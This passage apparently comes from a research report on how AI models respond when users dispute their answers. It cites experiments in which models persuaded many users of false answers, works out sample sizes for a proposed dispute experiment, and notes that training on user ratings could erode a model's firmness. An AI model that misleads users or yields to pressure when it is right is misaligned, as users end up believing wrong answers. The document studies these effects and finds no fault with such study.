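
Stopping after one reply probably wouldn't achieve this by itself. In *Just the Facts*, a single message had about four fifths of the effect of a full conversation. If that also holds for wrong arguments, the outcome is the third row. Any greater reduction for wrong arguments than for right ones would have to come from the confidence level, from checkable sources, or from users who look the answer up because the assistant has stopped arguing.

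The model also has to keep giving reasons for its answers. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues compared conversations with a one-line message that only named an answer. In the early rounds, among people who received no feedback and had first disagreed with the model, conversations persuaded 81% when the model's answer was true and 48% when it was false. The one-line message persuaded 25% when the answer was true and 32% when it was false, so true answers had no advantage without reasons.

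Nobody has tested the whole combination. Kim and colleagues came close, with single replies that included reasons and sources, but their participants hadn't disputed anything and Theta gave no confidence level. The dispute experiment proposed earlier could include this response as a third option, although showing that it is selective would take many more disputes. In the last row of the table, the misleading rate falls by 12 percentage points compared with insisting and the correction rate by 3. Detecting the 9-point difference between those two changes takes about

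32 × (0.5 / 0.09)² ≈ 990

disputes in each of four groups, because the estimate combines the uncertainty of all four.

Users may also dislike an assistant that doesn't give in. Naveed and Fain tested the firmer of their versions of GPT-5.4-mini with a simulated user who kept pressing for a different answer. It was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default. The test mostly rewards firmness, since the simulated user was usually wrong. But the people who talked with the firmer version found it less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy than the default, so a developer that trains its models on user ratings could end up removing that firmness.
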